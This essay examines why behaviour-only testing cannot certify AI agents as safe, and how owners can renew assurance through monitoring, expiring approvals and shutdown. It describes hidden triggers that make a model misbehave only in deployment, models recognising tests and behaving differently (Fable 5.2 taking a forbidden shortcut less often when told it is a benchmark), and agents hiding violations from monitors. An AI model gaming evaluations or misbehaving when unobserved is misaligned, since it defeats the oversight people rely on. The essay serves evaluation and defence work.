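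In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past without circular reasoning. Logic cannot prove it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because past experience is a guide to the future only if the assumption is already true. Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in 1955 with a word he invented, "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before that date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit two conflicting predictions, that all the other emeralds are green and that they are blue. An evaluator who assumes that the future will resemble the past therefore also has to say in what respect, and why.

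Software can easily change its behaviour on a set date, whereas nobody knows how an emerald could change colour on one. One line of code that checks the date can make a program safe only until tonight. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

A language model with fixed weights has no clock, so it can switch to unsafe behavior on a particular date only if something it reads reveals the date, such as a log entry or a news article. Apart from gradual drift, which needs no such signal, the danger comes from input that the agent reads in use but never read in a test.

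### Histories that no test reaches

Shuo Liu formalizes this in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (2026). A history is everything an agent has read and done so far, and an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after each history. If a set of tests can reach only certain histories, an agent B could behave exactly like a safe agent A after all of those histories but delete customers' files after some others.

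The probability of a test transcript is a product over its steps:

P(transcript) = ∏ π(a_t | h_t) × E(o_t | h_t, a_t).

Here h_t is the history before step t, a_t is the agent's action, and o_t is the response from its surroundings. The agent's rule is π, and E describes how the surroundings respond. A and B have the same π after every history in this product, so each transcript has the same probability under both. Anything an evaluator calculates from the transcripts, including violation counts and another model's grades, therefore has the same distribution under both. Repeating the same tests would not distinguish A from B.

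A better way of scoring the tests would not rule out an agent that passes them all and is still unsafe in use. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) considers systems that have identical test evidence but call for different decisions about release. No statistic computed from that evidence can tell them apart, so the decision requires a new measurement or an added assumption. The paper recommends that benchmark reports state how often their evidence is enough to settle the decision.

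Finite tests can't cover every possible history of an agent with no planned end. If the longest test lasts 10,000 steps, every longer history is untested, and an agent that runs continuously will soon pass that length. Restarts that clear the agent's context and notes keep its histories short, but it can still meet surroundings that the tests didn't include.

A new harness can also produce histories that earlier tests never reached. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of security flaws of a common type. When other researchers used a different harness with the same model, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first result depended on the harness as well as the model, so it would have been a poor guide to what an attacker could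 do with the model.

More testing helps if the tests can reach the bad histories, even if they seldom do. Shuo Liu shows that if a test episode reaches them with probability ε, the number of episodes needed to detect the difference with a fixed probability grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large an error this can cause. In his model, some feature of the input, called a trigger, makes an unsafe agent misbehave. Without the trigger, its outputs are identical to a safe agent's. The result uses three quantities:

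- ε is an upper limit on the probability that a test contains the trigger.
- δ is a lower limit on the probability that an episode in use contains it.
- L is the difference between the unsafe agent's average loss with the trigger and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a violation counts as 1 and anything else as 0, L is the amount by which the trigger raises the chance of a violation.

An evaluator runs m independent tests, sees only the agent's outputs, and estimates its average loss in use. Whatever method they choose, their average error for at least one of the two agents is no less than

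(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If mε is at most 1/6, then (1 − ε)^m is at least 5/6, so the error is at least (5/24)δL, or about 0.208δL.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no trigger appears. The two agents then produce the same record, so the evaluator must give both the same estimate, although their true losses differ by at least δL. The estimate's errors for the two agents therefore add up to at least δL, and the average error for at least one of the agents is at least half of δL(1 − ε)^m. This bound is twice as large as Srivastava's, which is correct but looser than necessary.

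Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files whenever the folder names are in Turkish, so L is 1. Turkish folder names appear in a tenth of episodes in use (δ = 0.1) but in only one test in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001).

| Tests | Chance that none has Turkish folder names | Srivastava's lower bound on the average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.9 |
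| 30,000 | 5% | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0001 |

With 1,000 tests, mε is 0.1, so the simpler formula applies and gives a bound of 2.1 percentage points. The evaluator would probably see no violations and, by the rule of three, report a violation rate of at most 0.3%, even though the true rate in use is 10%. If Turkish folder names could never appear in the tests, ε would be zero and the bound would stay at 2.5 percentage points however many tests the evaluator ran.

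An agent can pass every test and still be unsafe in use even if nobody has planted a trigger in it. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car whose tests include little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on almost every trip.

The bound assumes that the evaluator draws tests at random from a fixed mix. An evaluator who chose each test based on earlier results might try other languages. Srivastava's bound for such evaluators is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.002 percentage points after 1,000 tests in this example. It assumes that triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in testing. The gap can be large even against a clever evaluator if someone in deployment has a secret key that produces the trigger. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no efficient evaluator without the key could find the trigger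 by trying inputs.

### Do models recognise tests?

The clearest difference between testing and use may be the signs that a test is under way. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that as models reason better, the test environment can become information that an agent acts on. An invented company or an inbox with only six emails might be enough to show an agent that it is being tested. If an agent behaves well only when it thinks it is in a test, the absence of those signs is a trigger, with ε near zero and δ near one.

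Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the internal states of six models. When the probe compared a random test prompt with a random prompt from ordinary use, it ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, where guessing would give 50%. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on test awareness in a study by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. Chinese models had scored near zero a few months earlier, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, have since released a tool that evaluators can use to measure how easily models recognise each benchmark.

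A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. Two other results suggest that recognising a test often has little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning that their willingness to comply with requests depended on whether they thought they were being observed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and these results may not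 apply to newer models.

### Does recognition change what they do?

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, seems to react more strongly than its predecessor to being told it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If the 34% reflected behaviour in use, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate how often it takes the shortcut by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

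The added line also hints at what the test is for, which could matter more than knowing that it is a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In both settings, an agent on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective moved them substantially in the other. The gaps between testing and use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

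These results count against the idea that models generally behave better when they know someone is testing them. For the models and situations that Hsu and Arnesen studied, tests made agents look more dangerous than they were. But an agent that behaves better in use than in tests on average could still do something terrible in one rare kind of situation.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates whether the model's awareness of being tested made its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal state linked this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The objection is serious. If none of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts contained a violation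 and awareness made no difference in the other 57%, the share that would have contained a violation in real use could be anything from zero to 43%.

An outside evaluator once declined to assess a model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites this as a sign of how serious the problem has become.

### Assumptions that link tests to use

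Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests which tempt an agent to misbehave can demonstrate misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment. That is right if the case for alignment rests on the tests alone. Shuo Liu concludes that test results can support a claim about use when a further assumption, which he calls a bridge assumption, connects the two. The table lists the main kinds of bridge assumption and how an owner might support each.

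| Assumption | How it restores the inference | Possible support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests reach every kind of history that matters in use | A and B can no longer differ only where nobody looks | Test cases from real use, and runs as long as real ones |
| The agent's structure limits what it can do after untested histories | B becomes impossible, or its difference from A becomes harmless | A verified guard, or restarts that clear everything the agent has saved |
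| Trusted evidence other than behaviour rules out agents like B | The record no longer has to separate A from B | Readings of internal states, after checks on models with known triggers |

The rule of three already relies on an assumption of this kind, that every episode in testing and use has the same probability of a violation. An owner can instead make the weaker assumption that no kind of episode is more than C times as common in use as in the tests. The violation rate in use is then at most C times the rate in the tests, so n clean tests give an upper bound of 3C/n on the rate in use.

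For the agent with Turkish folder names, C is 1,000. The bound is 300% after 1,000 clean tests, which is uninformative, and 10% after 30,000. The bound is valid, but calculating it requires knowing C. Counts of real episodes can justify a value of C, but only for the kinds of situation that somebody has thought to count. No finite C exists for a kind that never occurs in the tests.

The guard on deletions is the best-supported bridge in the table because it also works after untested histories. If no simple guard can recognise a violation, the owner has to rely on one of the replies below.

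### How likely is the worst case?

Both theorems are about the worst agent that fits the record. Srivastava states that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers, and an evaluator may reasonably think agents like B are rare.

But even a small suspicion can remain after any number of tests. In the earlier example, the agent had a 90% chance of being fault-free, a 9% chance of having a fairly frequent fault and a 1% chance of having a rarer one. Clean tests nearly eliminated the 9% chance but not the 1% chance. If that 1% is the chance that the agent is like B, more tests of the same kind can't reduce it, so confidence that the agent will never fail depends on the basis for the 1% figure.

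*The limits of black box evaluations*, an online essay, asks readers who "know" that such examples do not apply to current models how they know it. They may know that nobody trained the new model to have a trigger, or that earlier models behaved in use much as they did in tests. Those are good reasons, but neither comes from the new model's test record.

The reply is stronger against a deliberate time bomb than against ordinary gaps in testing. A model is unlikely to acquire a secret trigger date by accident, but a large deployment will almost certainly include an unfamiliar language or a run longer than any test. Development can also increase the share of remaining failures that tests cannot reveal, because developers fix the ones that tests do reveal.

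### Evidence from inside the model

Two agents that give the same answers in every test may still work differently inside. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. By altering the numbers that the model computes internally, they then got it to act in tests the way it acted in ordinary use. So internal methods can expose this kind of change in behaviour, at least when researchers know it is there because they built it.

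*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed parts of the model's internal state associated with fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that its awareness of tests had been improving its results. But the suppression may have changed other things too, and there was no known answer to check the result against. Sonnet 4.5 is also an older model.

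Srivastava also proves that an evaluator with internal access can avoid his lower bound, using a probe that detects the trigger to estimate the average loss in use to any chosen precision. If the probe catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs, an estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 62,000 samples from use and as many from tests. However, the samples from use contribute more to this result than the probe does, because an evaluator who has them could run the agent on them and count the violations. By a standard inequality, 738 samples would then be enough for the same precision.

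A probe of a model's internals that works in tests may not work in deployment, so relying on it there requires separate justification. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a probe for test awareness is only a proxy, and that checking it requires data from deployment.

*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues against requiring evidence about a model's internal workings before release. It points out that institutions have long supervised human experts without fully understanding how they think, and proposes that regulators approve each specific use of a model after checking it for that use. Narrowing the use makes it easier for tests to cover what will happen. But people have much less experience of how a new model fails than of how human experts fail, and even a narrow use can continue for longer than any test of it.

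### Making tests more like use

The most direct remedy is to base the tests on real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers had a new model respond to representative conversations from real users and measured how often it behaved badly. They found that this generally predicted behaviour after release better than traditional tests did, and that it helped with test awareness. Developers can also compare each prediction with the rate they observe after release, and so gradually learn how far to trust the method.

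There is some evidence that improvements on realistic tests carry over to real use. OpenAI found that when its long-running model got better at tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. The company advises that tests match real runs in length and mix of tasks. The finding is a good reason to expect fewer repeats of known failures, but it gives no bound on new kinds of failure.

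Replaying old conversations is harder for agents, because the new model may call a tool that the old one did not, and somebody then has to simulate the tool's reply. The recordings also come from an earlier model, so they may leave out situations that the new model would create. As OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, so the most informative data are often available only to the company whose model is being tested.

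A simulation also does not necessarily match real use just because models rarely mention being tested in it. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release*, one participant said that models sometimes suspect a test during real use, for example when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. In some comparisons, models mentioned tests less often in simulation than in real deployment.

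Some differences between testing and real use will remain because a test has to be safe. An evaluator can give an agent a simulated bank account, but cannot let it empty a real one to find out whether it would. Even a perfect simulation ends when the test does. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that if inspection ends once the agent is approved, the excess harm that a hidden attacker could cause grows in proportion to the length of the deployment.

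## Can assurance be renewed while the agent keeps running?

An owner can approve a limited amount of operation instead of an unlimited deployment, then use the new evidence to decide about the next stretch. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" confidence and illustrate it with a small test fleet of driverless vehicles. The evaluator wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stretch, and starts out 80% sure that the vehicles have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Over a short test period, a rate that low is almost equivalent to zero, so an accident-free record supports about three times as much further operation. One vehicle runs for a month, three run for the next month, and nine for the month after. If all 13 vehicle-months are accident-free, they support another 39, which is 4.3 months for nine vehicles.

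Each approval covers a limited period of operation, so evidence can support it. Whether a series of approvals supports a claim about unlimited operation depends on how their risks accumulate.

### A lifetime risk budget

If each monthly approval allows a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one over 1,000 months (about 83 years) is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The table compares this with two schedules in which the risk falls each month.

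| Risk in month k | Chance of a violation within 10 months | 1,000 months | 1 million months | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | about 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% ÷ k | 0.29% | 0.75% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.1% ÷ k² | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The middle row would satisfy almost anybody in practice, but the bound that clean operation alone provides starts far too high. If an agent does the same amount of work every month, the rule of three limits the expected violations in the next month to 3/k after k clean months. After a clean year, the bound is still 0.25 violations. Lowering it to 0.1% requires a clean record equivalent to 3,000 months of operation. Another 1,000 clean months lower it only to 0.075%, and the bounds for those 1,000 months add up to 86%.

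Changing the size of the fleet doesn't help, because extra copies add episodes that need assurance as fast as they add evidence. If total operation grows from N episodes to N + n, the bound on expected violations in the n new episodes is 3n/N, which is never less than 3 ln((N + n)/N). Every doubling of total operation therefore adds at least 3 ln 2, or about two expected violations, to the sum of the bounds, however the owner divides the new episodes into approvals.

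Keeping the total risk finite requires ever more evidence from outside the deployment. An owner with a lifetime risk budget of 1% could allow a risk of 0.61%/k² in month k, since the sum of 1/k² is about 1.645. Under the rule of three, that requires failure-free tests equivalent to about 490 months of operation before the first month, 71,000 before the twelfth and 4.9 million before the hundredth. Strengthening the safeguards may be easier than testing this much, but a single improvement isn't enough, because even a hazard cut a hundredfold adds up without limit if it then stays constant. If the owner could halve the risk every year, the lifetime total would be at most twice the first year's risk.

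Even one accident per 100 million kilometres adds up over unlimited driving, so the evaluator's 80% confidence does not cap the vehicle fleet's lifetime risk. An 80% probability that the hazard is exactly zero would cap that risk at 20%, however many approvals followed, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be that confident of zero hazard in cars for public roads.

### Repeated looks at the data

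Renewal also means computing the same statistics repeatedly, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one look, at a sample size chosen in advance. When an analyst tests a running average at the 5% level, ten equally spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and a hundred looks raise it to about 37%. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recall in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

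The rule of three remains valid when a developer checks the record repeatedly, as long as the count never restarts. A record of 3,000 clean episodes is possible only if every shorter record was clean too, so the earlier checks add no new chances of error. Restarting the count makes the rule invalid. An agent that commits a violation once in 500 episodes on average has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 in a row without one. Suppose its developer responds to each violation with a patch that has no effect, then counts again from zero. The agent will reach 3,000 consecutive clean episodes after about 200,000 episodes on average, and the developer will then report an upper bound on the violation rate that is half the true rate.

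For records that contain violations, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop intervals that stay valid however often anyone looks. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals CI₁, CI₂, … for which

P(CI_t contains the true value at every time t) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary interval gives this guarantee separately for each t. A confidence sequence gives it for all t together, so the owner can stop, continue or renew for any reason. For a violation rate estimated from n independent episodes, one version of their formula extends the interval on each side of the observed rate by

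0.85 √((ln ln 2n + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/n).

With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, compared with at most 1.0 when the results are checked only once. Other versions stay within twice the ordinary width. A two-point margin is acceptable for a violation that happens in one in ten episodes, but useless for one that happens in one in a thousand.

Rare violations call for an e-process, which Ramdas and colleagues explain as a series of bets. To test the claim that an agent's violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is 5 in 1,000. Each violation multiplies the gambler's money by 5, and each clean episode multiplies it by 0.995/0.999. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 the bets are fair, because 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches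 $20 to 5%, even if somebody checks after every episode. The episodes need not be independent, as long as the chance of a violation in the next episode is at most 1 in 1,000 after any history.

### Detecting a rise in the violation rate

If the rate is 5 in 1,000 from the start, the gambler reaches $20 after about 740 episodes. A later rise takes much longer to detect because the gambler has been losing money in the meantime. After 10,000 episodes at the old rate, the $1 has typically shrunk to less than a ten-billionth of a dollar, and reaching $20 from there takes about 6,700 episodes at the new rate.

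The remedy is to top the gambler up to $1 whenever the money falls below that. A false alarm then becomes certain in the long run, so the guarantee has to be about how often false alarms happen. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo show that if the alarm goes off when the gambler reaches A dollars, the average time to a false alarm is at least A episodes. When the rate rises from p to q, the average delay before a true alarm is roughly

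ln A ÷ [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The table applies this to an old rate of 1 in 1,000, with at most one false alarm per million episodes on average. It assumes the gambler bets on the correct new rate. Detection takes a little longer if the gambler spreads the money over several possible rates.

| New violation rate | Episodes before the alarm | Violations before the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
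| 2 in 1,000 | 35,700 | 71 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 3,400 | 17 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 980 | 10 |

A fleet that completes a million episodes a day would detect the fivefold rise in about five minutes, while a single agent with 100 episodes a day would need 34 days. But the fleet could have a false alarm every day. Reducing that to one a year lengthens the delay only from about 3,400 episodes to about 4,900, because the delay grows with the logarithm of A.

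The last column matters most for safety. If both rates were a thousand times lower, reaching the same threshold would take about 3.4 million episodes, but still about 17 violations. This kind of monitoring suits violations that an owner can tolerate more than a dozen times.

### Monitoring language models in use

Using language models to score other models' work makes continuous monitoring cheap, but a falling score may mean either that the product got worse or that the scoring model, called the judge, changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. The method uses one e-process to monitor the product and another to monitor the fixed items. It identified the cause in all 60 runs where the judge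 silently moved from one version of Google's Gemini to another, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge was given a stricter scoring prompt. An ordinary test repeated after every observation raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li also found that when quality fell in only one topic, a monitor of the overall average never detected the fall, but monitors for separate topics did. These experiments used existing datasets and measured quality scores, so they do not show how well the method would detect rare safety violations in a live agent.

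An owner may also be running a different model without knowing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months, using the probabilities each model gave to a single token. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. A small shift in those probabilities may not affect safety, but the owner would have to check. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its systems, though random sampling could also explain the difference.

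In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that when an alarm signals a change of this kind, the owner may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. In the meantime, the owner can switch to a fallback, send decisions to a person or turn off a feature. OpenAI went further with its long-running model, pausing access until it had tested new safeguards.

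### What an update does to old evidence

Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, a record of past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record, so a clean record must start again from zero after every update. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. They ask the evaluator for φ, the probability that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, then calculate the minimum confidence that the two versions' records together can justify.

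The result depends on exactly what the evaluator believes. In one driverless-car example, the evaluator is 95% confident (φ = 95%) that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the target is at most one fatal event in 100 million miles. Clean miles with the old version at first raise confidence in the new one, but after roughly 500 million miles they start to lower it. This happens because the remaining 5% could all belong to the case in which the old version is extraordinarily safe and the new one is not, and a very long clean record makes that case more likely.

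Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger belief, that the new version has probability φ of being no worse *whatever* the old version's failure rate is. With an unlimited clean record for the old version and n clean episodes for the new one, confidence that the new version meets a required rate p is then at least

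φ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n],

where ε is the stricter rate that the developers were aiming for. Take φ = 95%, p = 1 in 1,000 and ε = 1 in 100,000. Confidence starts at 95%, the same as φ, and rises to 98.1% after 1,000 clean episodes and 99.7% after 3,000. Even a perfect record for the old version cannot lift the starting point above φ.

This stronger belief is reasonable when an engineer adds an independent safety check and changes nothing else, since the new system should then fail only where the old one did. An owner who adds a guard to an agent could argue this way. The argument doesn't apply to replacing the language model with a newer one, because the new model, even if it is safer on average, can fail in situations that the old one handled well, as some of the newer models did when they inherited another agent's history.

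Doubt about updates also accumulates. If each update independently has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance that 100 updates introduce none is 37%. An agent that started with a 90% chance of being fault-free would then have a 33% chance, unless later evidence restores it. Fixing faults does not necessarily reverse the decline. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

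### Approvals that expire

When an approval has an expiry date, the agent stops by default unless someone produces new evidence. The limit should count episodes or irreversible actions as well as days, because a growing fleet reaches the amount of operation that the evidence supports in fewer days. Bishop and colleagues describe five industrial vehicles that run cleanly for 24 months. With an initial 92% confidence that the vehicles have no dangerous fault, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence. That is ten years for five vehicles, but only about ten months if the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year keeps this horizon above 15 months throughout.

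The approval should also lapse when its assumptions fail, for example when the model changes or a run exceeds the longest tested length. Planned restarts that clear the agent's context and notes can keep each run within that length, so the test evidence still applies.

The owner needs a written record of the assumptions to know which ones to watch. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to connect this argument to operational data. They do this with safety performance indicators, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold and so supports or undermines a particular claim (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024).

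One claim about the spending guard is that every payment goes through it. The indicator could be the number of payments that appear on the owner's bank and card statements but not in the guard's log. The threshold would be zero, so a single missing payment would invalidate the claim, even if total spending was still under $1,000. Another indicator could be how often the agent meets malicious web pages in use compared with in the tests.

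Proposals for AI safety cases adopt the same idea of continual revision, but this is hard to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming data, the difficulty of updating an argument automatically when the AI's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. An indicator is also only as good as the argument that connects it to harm. For example, a low count of near misses could mean that the agent is safe or that nobody is recording them.

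### Noticing, reacting and stopping

Renewal can limit harm only if somebody notices violations before they cause serious harm and can then stop the agent. If the checking procedure finds half of all violations, the alarm in the fivefold example still goes off after about 17 detected violations, but by then about 34 will have happened. If an agent gets better at hiding violations as it commits more, the alarm may never go off.

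A record can also have too little detail to use safely. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows or overrides a driverless car's next move. It can fail by braking needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move. They show that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an evaluator tries to be cautious. A safe outcome after braking also does not show that braking was necessary. The owner of a guarded agent has the same problem with blocked actions, and has to work out what would have happened without the guard.

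Some violations are discovered long after they happen. If a fleet completes a million episodes a day, 5 in 1,000 mislead a customer, and the first complaints arrive after 30 days, 150,000 violations will have occurred by then. The statistical delay of a few minutes is negligible in comparison. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers monitoring substitute measures that are available sooner, but the owner needs evidence that the substitute rises when the violation rate does.

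A shutdown has to stop whatever the agent has set up, as well as the agent itself. The agent may have scheduled payments or started programs on other machines, and an owner who tests only whether the main process ends may miss them. The owner can test for this by ordering a shutdown in the middle of real work and checking what is still running or scheduled.

### When the first violation is irreversible

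A rule that stops an agent after its first violation does not change the chance of at least one violation in T episodes, which is still 1 − S(T). The rule only prevents later violations, which helps if the first is a wrong refund but not if it is the release of a dangerous pathogen.

Strigini illustrates the difference with an example about new airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100. A passenger on a new type's first flight then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, 1,000 flights without an accident reduce the estimated risk to about 1.5 in 10 million, so a regulator who renewed the approval at that point would have excellent evidence for doing so.

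Before the first flight, however, there was a 10% chance that the type was a bad one, and a bad type has only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash. About one new type in ten would therefore crash within its first 1,000 flights. Flying fewer aircraft at first would delay that crash and could prevent others, but it would not make a first crash less likely over those 1,000 flights.

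To prevent the first violation, the owner has to react to something that happens before it. Suppose a guard independently blocks 99% of an agent's attempts at a forbidden action. If the owner permanently shuts the agent down after the first blocked attempt, the chance that an attempt ever succeeds is at most 1%, however long the agent would have run. If the owner waits for ten blocked attempts, that limit rises to 9.6%. This works only for violations the guard has a chance to block. When an agent pays with a saved card, no blocked attempt warns the owner first, so protection against the first payment depends on what somebody found out before release and on the card's spending limit.
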